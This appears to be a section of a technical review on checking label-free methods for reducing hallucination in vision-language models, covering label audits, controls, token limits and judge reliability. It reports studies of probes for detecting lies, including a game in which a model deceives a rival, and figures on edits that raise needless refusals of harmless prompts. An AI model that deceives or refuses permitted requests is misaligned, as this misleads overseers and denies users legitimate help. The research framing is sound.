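### Failures that nobody notices

Label-free methods do well on ordinary benchmarks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that a simple prompting method recovered 83–100% of the improvement from gold-labelled examples. They also warn that the method may fail where people hold consistent, prominent beliefs that are wrong.

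Benchmarks have gold labels, so a failure there lowers the score. But nobody has the right answers in the uses that most need label-free methods. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the signal follows something other than truth, the labels will look just as confident and consistent, and the developer may learn of the problem only after serious harm.

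### Testing for rival properties

A developer can check for this kind of failure before relying on a signal. They first list the properties that could divide the data as neatly as truth does, such as a user's opinion or an answer's length, author or political leaning. For a method like CIPHER, the list would include traces of the image generator. They then build examples in which each property varies independently of truth, and check which properties the signal follows.

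Suppose a signal picks the right maths solution 95% of the time when the professor is right and 45% of the time when the professor is wrong. If both cases are equally common, its accuracy is a respectable 70%. But it agrees with the professor 95% of the time when the professor is right and 55% of the time when the professor is wrong, or 75% overall, so it follows the professor more closely than the truth.

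A developer needs some gold labels to measure accuracy, but can check without them whether the automatic labels depend on a cue, such as a professor's support for one solution. Moving that support to the other solution doesn't change the right answer, so any label that changes must depend on the cue. The developer can then remove such cues from the prompts or train the model to ignore them. Labels that stay the same may still be wrong, because they may follow some other property.

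More data of the same kind won't help a probe distinguish truth from another property if the two always agree in those data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the answer the model should give always matches the true bit. A probe for the true bit, trained with gold labels on conversations with allies, scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though they also had about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals.

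von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied this approach to eight published probes for detecting lies and other falsehoods. They built three sets of examples, each of which pits truth against one rival property:

- Probability: examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- A character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but has no instruction to say so.
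- Obedience: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]".

All eight probes failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests, even though the added examples targeted only obedience. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which three properties to test, so any property they didn't think of would go untested.

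## Checking an edit that was made without labels

Testing for rival properties helps a developer choose a signal, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting labels are wrong or whether the edit does what the developer wants. Checking either requires gold labels, though usually only a few hundred. A careful team would check the automatic labels first, because this takes little effort and a bad result lets the team avoid a wasted training run.

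### Auditing the labels

Reviewers check a random sample of the automatic labels by hand. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the sample needed to estimate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 385 labels. A sample of 100 would give a margin of about 6 points.

The formula fails if the reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose they check 300 labels and all are right. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

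At *DreamRealm*'s price for simple yes/no checks, 385 labels would cost about 22 yuan. At *DetailVerifyBench*'s prices, 385 long captions would cost 4,600 to 6,500 yuan.

A single error rate can hide that most errors are in one direction, and such errors do the most damage in training. Neuhaus and Hein found errors in 9.3% of POPE's "yes" labels and 1.7% of its "no" labels. Pooling the two would give an error rate of 5.5%, which doesn't show that most of the errors are wrong "yes" labels. It is safer to sample each kind of label separately and sort the errors by cause. Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass.

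Neuhaus and Hein had two reviewers agree on each label and let them answer "ambiguous". Without that option, the measured error rate for "yes" labels could have been anywhere from 9.3% to 23.1%, depending on how the reviewers settled the doubtful cases. Reviewers also shouldn't see the automatic label before they decide, since it could sway them.

### Controls for the edit

An edit can reduce hallucination for reasons unrelated to its labels. To check for this, the team repeats the procedure with one component replaced by something useless.

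| Replacement | What it means if the result is just as good |
|---|---|
| A random direction instead of the estimated one | Any disturbance of the hidden states has this effect |
| An unrelated picture instead of the counterfactual one | The content of the altered picture doesn't matter |
| The same labels, shuffled among the examples | The labels contribute nothing, and the benefit comes from the rest of the training |

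A random direction is a weak control. LLaVA-1.5's hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, so a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of a state's squared length on average. Projecting it out changes almost nothing, and nearly any estimated direction would beat it. A fair control has to change the hidden states by as much as the real edit does. For CIPHER, directions from harmlessly altered photos would be a better control.

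Shuffling the labels several times is a simple way to test whether a result is due to chance. If the labels were useless, the real labelling would be no better than a random shuffle, and with 19 shuffles it would beat them all only one time in 20.

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran a control of this kind on attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which other tokens a token draws information from. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, they picked 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads that seemed to be involved in inventing objects. They fine-tuned only those heads, with human-written COCO captions as the chosen answers and the model's own hallucinated captions as the rejected ones. For the control, they trained 32 random heads, spread over the layers in the same way, on the same data.

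On 200 photos, CHAIR-S was 40.0% after training the random heads, no better than without training, and 10.0% after training the selected ones. So the choice of heads matters, but it is less clear how much, because training the selected heads gave 26.5% in the main test on 400 other photos. The difference between 10.0% and 26.5% is too large to be chance, so some setting probably differed between the two tests.

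A control can also show how much one part of a method contributes. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an edit that switches on and off while the model writes. The edit lowered CHAIR-S from 53.0% to 29.0%. A simpler fixed rule, adjusted to switch the edit on equally often, lowered it to 30.5%, so the more elaborate timing accounts for only 1.5 points of the 24-point reduction.

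### Gold labels that nobody used for tuning

The next step is to measure the edit on gold-labelled data that was not used to choose its settings. Sandhu and colleagues chose their heads on 200 photos and ran the main test on 400 others. But Dastmalchi and colleagues seem to have tuned CIPHER on the same test they report results on.

Reusing the test data to choose settings makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a team tries five settings that are all equally good, with a true CHAIR-S of 50%. On 500 photos, each measured score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the five errors were independent, the best score would be about 2.6 points too low on average. The team would normally test every setting on the same photos, so the errors would be correlated and the bias would be smaller.

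Gold labels can also enter a method unexpectedly, through the choice of training example. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) present OSGA, a successor to their method of drawing the caption, in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*. OSGA learns one steering vector from a single photo and adds it to the hidden states for every later photo. They call it self-supervised because the model writes both the good and the bad caption used to learn the vector. But they choose the photo by sampling several captions for each candidate and taking the one whose captions vary most in CHAIR score, and computing CHAIR requires COCO's human-made object lists.

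Their own comparison suggests that the human labels in those lists preserved about ten points of recall but did not improve CHAIR-S. With photos picked at random, CHAIR-S averaged 24.6% and recall 67.4%. With the photo picked using CHAIR, CHAIR-S was 25.8% and recall 77.6%.

### When the gold labels are wrong

The test labels need checking too. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE's labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, the ranking of the 17 models they tested changed a lot. The table shows five of these models, with F1 averaged over POPE's three versions.

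| Model | "Yes" answers | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The original labels favoured models that often say yes. When a label wrongly lists a motorcycle, a model that correctly says no is marked as having missed an object. With the corrected labels, the share of present objects that InternVL2.5-78B recognised rose from 83.1% to 93.4%.

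Errors in the original labels matter for edits against hallucination, because these edits tend to make a model say "no" more often, and some of those correct "no" answers would be counted as damage. The errors also hide mistakes. On the version with randomly chosen absent objects, correcting the labels raised Ovis2-4B's count of false "yes" answers from 24 to 49, and the count almost doubled for most models.

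### Is the improvement larger than chance?

The edit by Shi and colleagues that uses a drawn caption lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 53.0% to 47.8% on 500 photos, or from 265 captions to 239. If the two sets of captions came from separate samples of photos, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.53 × 0.47/500 + 0.478 × 0.522/500) = 3.2 points

The drop of 5.2 points is then about 1.65 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

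But both sets of captions describe the same photos, and a paired test takes advantage of this. It ignores the captions whose status didn't change and compares the number the edit fixed with the number it spoiled:

z = (fixed − spoiled) / √(fixed + spoiled)

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the edit fixed 36 captions and spoiled 10, z is 26/√46, or 3.8, which is very strong evidence. If it fixed 113 and spoiled 87, z is 26/√200, or 1.8, and the improvement could be luck. The published totals fit either case, but researchers could settle the matter by also reporting how many captions the edit fixed and how many it spoiled.

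Sandhu and colleagues used paired tests. One of their edits leaves the weights unchanged and makes object words less likely when the selected heads' attention to the image is low. It lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 31.0% on 400 photos, a drop of about 1.8 standard errors if one ignores the pairing. For the paired test, they flipped the sign of each photo's change at random and averaged the changes over all photos, repeating this 10,000 times. The random average was at least as large as the real one in 2.9% of the repeats, so the improvement probably wasn't luck. For CHAIR-I the figure was 21%, so the edit may not have lowered the share of invented objects.

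### What else the edit changed

The team needs to measure recall and caption length as well as CHAIR. Sandhu and colleagues' full method, which combines the trained heads with the penalty on object words, lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 23.0%, but it also cut recall from 78% to 70% and the average caption from 61 to 30 words. They partly attribute the shorter captions to their training data, because the COCO captions they used as chosen answers are shorter than those LLaVA writes by itself.

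To separate the two effects, they set the same limit on caption length for both models.

| Token limit | Unedited: CHAIR-S | Unedited: words | Edited: CHAIR-S | Edited: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.2% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 43.7 |

Most of the edit's apparent benefit at 128 tokens seems to come from writing less. At that limit, the edit appears to remove more than half of the problem, but the unedited captions are nearly twice as long as the edited ones. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6.5 when the edited captions at 128 tokens (44 words) are compared with the unedited ones at 64 tokens (50 words). This comparison is fairer but still rough, because the token limit cuts off many of the unedited captions in mid-description. Sandhu and colleagues call a fully length-matched test the most important control they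 lack.

Another approach is to count invented objects per 100 tokens, as *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 has a rate of 1.12. This rate doesn't fully correct for caption length either. Stopping early still lowers it because invented objects tend to come late in a caption, as *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) also reports.

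An edit can also reduce general ability, by widely varying amounts. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) compute a direction in the hidden states from contrasting responses and use it to adjust the weights of individual attention heads and neurons. They used one version to make models refuse disguised harmful requests. In the table, "Other tasks" is the average accuracy on maths, programming and commonsense questions.

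| Model | Harmful requests refused | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |

The edit barely reduced Qwen's accuracy but cut the large LLaMA's by nearly a third. A team can't assume that a result on one model will hold for its own model.

The remaining risk is that the edit makes the model worse on inputs that needed no correction. For captions, the team can run the edit on photos the model already describes correctly, as Shi and colleagues did. For refusals, Sun and colleagues used about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. The edited LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused 66.4% of them, up from 60.1% before the edit. They also tested ordinary steering at a strength that caused about as many needless refusals, and it stopped only 60.5% of the harmful requests.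 Comparing methods at similar rates of needless refusal is more informative than comparing their best scores, since almost any method can stop more attacks by refusing more of everything.

### Why LLaVA-1.5 starts at 53.0% in one paper and 20.4% in another

The higher figure comes from Shi and colleagues and the lower one from Dastmalchi and colleagues, who stopped captions at 64 tokens. *OPERA* (2023) shows how much such a limit matters.

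| Source | Token limit | CHAIR-S, unedited LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dastmalchi and colleagues | 64 | 20.4% |
| *OPERA* | 64 | 20.6% |
| Sandhu and colleagues | 64 | 28.0% |
| *OPERA* | 512 | 45.0% |
| Sandhu and colleagues | 128 | 51.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | not stated | 53.0% |

The two rows from *OPERA* differ only in the token limit. Shi and colleagues don't state a limit, but it was probably above 64 tokens, because their captions average 92 words and Sandhu and colleagues got only about 50 words from 64 tokens. Most of the increase comes between 64 and 128 tokens. For LLaVA-1.5 with the OPERA decoding method, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 19.0% at 64 tokens, 44.2% at 128 and 45.6% at 256. Most captions have probably ended on their own by 128 tokens.

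Length doesn't explain everything, because at 64 tokens Sandhu and colleagues' figure is still 7 points above the one in *OPERA*, which is more than chance would usually produce. They used different photos, a slightly different prompt and perhaps a different scoring program. The way the model picks its words also matters. *OPERA* gives 20.6% at 64 tokens when LLaVA always takes the most probable word, and 26.2% when it picks at random among the likely ones. Rewording the request can have an even larger effect. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), a better prompt alone lowered another model, InstructBLIP, from 59.1% to 45.1%, a bigger drop than many edits achieve.

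The token limit can even decide whether a method seems to work. The OPERA method lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-S by 6.4 points at 64 tokens but by 0.4 points at 512, compared with always taking the most probable word. CIPHER's results come from short captions and those of Shi and colleagues from long ones, so readers can't tell from the published numbers which edit is better. To find out, a team has to rerun both on the same photos, with the same prompt and limit. It should also check the formulas, because *OPERA* swaps the definitions of CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I, although its results seem to follow the usual ones.

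Papers still use both limits. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026), for example, sets 512 tokens.

### Photos from somewhere else

CHAIR and the standard version of POPE both use COCO photos and the same 80 kinds of object. An edit could fit patterns specific to COCO, such as by making the model less likely to report chairs near dining tables, and do well on both tests without helping much elsewhere.

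Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, went looking for mistakes outside COCO. For a given object, their program searches a huge collection of web images for photos that don't contain it but make the model say they do:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without showing it.
2. In one version of the method, an image generator turns each description into a picture and adjusts it until the vision-language model answers yes while an object detector finds nothing.
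3. The program retrieves 20 real images for each description or picture. It keeps those where the model says yes and the detector says no.
4. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones and filters them in the same way, to check that the mistake isn't a one-off.
5. It groups the surviving images into clusters.

With three models and 380 kinds of object, this produced more than 19,000 clusters containing over 950,000 images. Some mistakes are easy to understand, such as identifying a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, on an empty mountainside. Others are odd. For example, one model, PaliGemma, identified leopards in photos of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. POPE would never test for this mistake because its questions are drawn from COCO's objects.

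Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B. It uses yes/no questions, as POPE does, but its images without the object are much harder. Neuhaus and Hein recommend DASH-B alongside their corrected labels because many models have little room to improve on POPE.

The search uses no human labels, so it depends on the detector to exclude images that contain the object. Augustin and colleagues made the detector very sensitive, which discards some usable images but rarely lets through one that contains the object. The search also selects images because models fail on them, so a score on these images can show whether an edit helped but is a poor measure of how often the model hallucinates on ordinary photos. A team that trains on images from this search, as Augustin and colleagues did with PaliGemma, needs to test on images from a different source.

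### A different judge

Many pipelines use a judge model to make the labels or to grade the result, and its mistakes can imitate success. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a hallucination. The judge catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers. It then reports

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5%

If an edit lowers the true rate to 20%, the judge reports 16%. If another edit leaves the true rate at 30% but makes the errors subtler, so that the judge catches only 40% of them, it reports 15.5%, and the useless edit looks slightly better than the good one. To tell the two apart, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts before and after the edit.

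Studies of automatic metrics suggest that this worry is realistic. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two automatic ways of grading answers against human verdicts. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, missed many factual errors, while a judge model's grades matched the human verdicts much more closely. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found weak or no correlation between hallucination metrics on two datasets. One metric scored well on a set of dialogues only because it marked nearly everything as hallucinated. A second metric did well on one dataset but worse than guessing on another.

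Judge models have limits too. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), six language models missed many of the hallucinations in real conversations. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of the field, adds that benchmarks define and mark hallucinations so differently that a detector's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. Teams therefore need to check a judge on their own kind of data, even if its published score is good.

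Replacing the judge shows how much a result depends on it. Sun and colleagues used Steer2Edit to make LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct more truthful. A judge model, QwQ-32B, labelled 408 of the model's responses as truthful or hallucinated, and the researchers derived the direction for the edit from the contrast between the two groups. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel the same responses and repeated the edit with all other settings unchanged.

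| Labels from | TruthfulQA | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6% | 66.3% |

The edit improved truthfulness with either judge, by 12.8 points with QwQ's labels and 10.3 with Claude's. Scores on other tasks fell by three points with QwQ's labels but did not fall with Claude's. A team that had tried only QwQ might have concluded that improving truthfulness weakens other abilities. The comparison also favoured QwQ, because Sun and colleagues had tuned the settings with its labels.

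The judges agreed on 342 of the 408 responses, or 83.8%. Some of that agreement is luck, because both called most responses truthful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Given how often each judge said "truthful", chance alone would produce 52.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.66. The human annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* reached 0.80, though on different material. Most of the disagreements went one way, with Claude rejecting 55 responses that QwQ had accepted and QwQ rejecting only 11 that Claude had accepted. At least one judge must be consistently too strict or too lenient, but this comparison can't show which. Sun and colleagues point out that agreement between judges doesn't make the labels correct. If both models have learned the same misconception, replacing one with the other won't correct the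 labels it affects.

### Checking every round

If the procedure repeats, with the edited model supplying new labels, the team should measure gold accuracy in every round, not just at the end, to catch a late collapse. Each round should use the same questions. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 174 questions, and with that many, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 3.8 points. If the questions changed each time, a two-point drop between rounds would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. With the same questions, the team can count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

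The team should also track how much answers vary within a question and across questions. It's normal for answers to the same question to become more alike, but answers to different questions shouldn't. Suppose 0 is the right answer to 3 of 100 maths problems, and the model answers 0 on 4 of the 100 in the first round and 15 in the fifth. The model has probably begun to answer 0 by default, even if its average accuracy still looks healthy. For captions, the team can compare the share of photos in which the model mentions a chair with the share that contain one.

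Choosing the best round uses up these gold labels, just as choosing a layer does. The final score has to come from other questions.

### The human input that remains

The table lists what people or other models still contribute to each method. It leaves out gold labels that researchers used only to measure the final result.

| Method | Remaining input |
|---|---|
| Self-calibration (training on the model's own checks) | COCO's human-made object lists, in part of the reward |
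| CLOSE (caption filter) | Human annotations on 1,160 images, to choose layers |
| SelfCheckGPT | ChatGPT as the checker, in the best version |
| HaloScope | 100 reference answers, to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off |
| Truthfulness Separator Vector | 32 to 64 gold labels |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | Hand-written rules of logic |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Gold labels to decide which group of statements is true |
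| Drawing the caption | An image generator; layer and strengths from an earlier editing method |
| OSGA | An image generator; COCO's object lists, to choose the training photo |
| Nullu | Correct captions; GPT-3.5 to falsify them; settings chosen by a search |
| CIPHER | COCO captions; GPT-3.5 and an image generator; the number of directions chosen by CHAIR score |
| ALEAHallu | GPT-4o as the judge of which descriptions contain hallucinations |
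| Steer2Edit (truthfulness) | A judge model for the labels; strengths chosen by scores on validation data |
| Consistency training against jailbreaks | A collection of harmful requests, filtered to those the model refuses when asked directly |
| *DreamRealm* | Gold answers; Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-Image-2; twelve annotators |
| APASI (injected hallucinations) | About twenty stock sentence patterns |
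| Self-Rewarded Training | About 174 gold-labelled problems, to decide when to stop |
| Voting with program checks | A second language model to write the programs |
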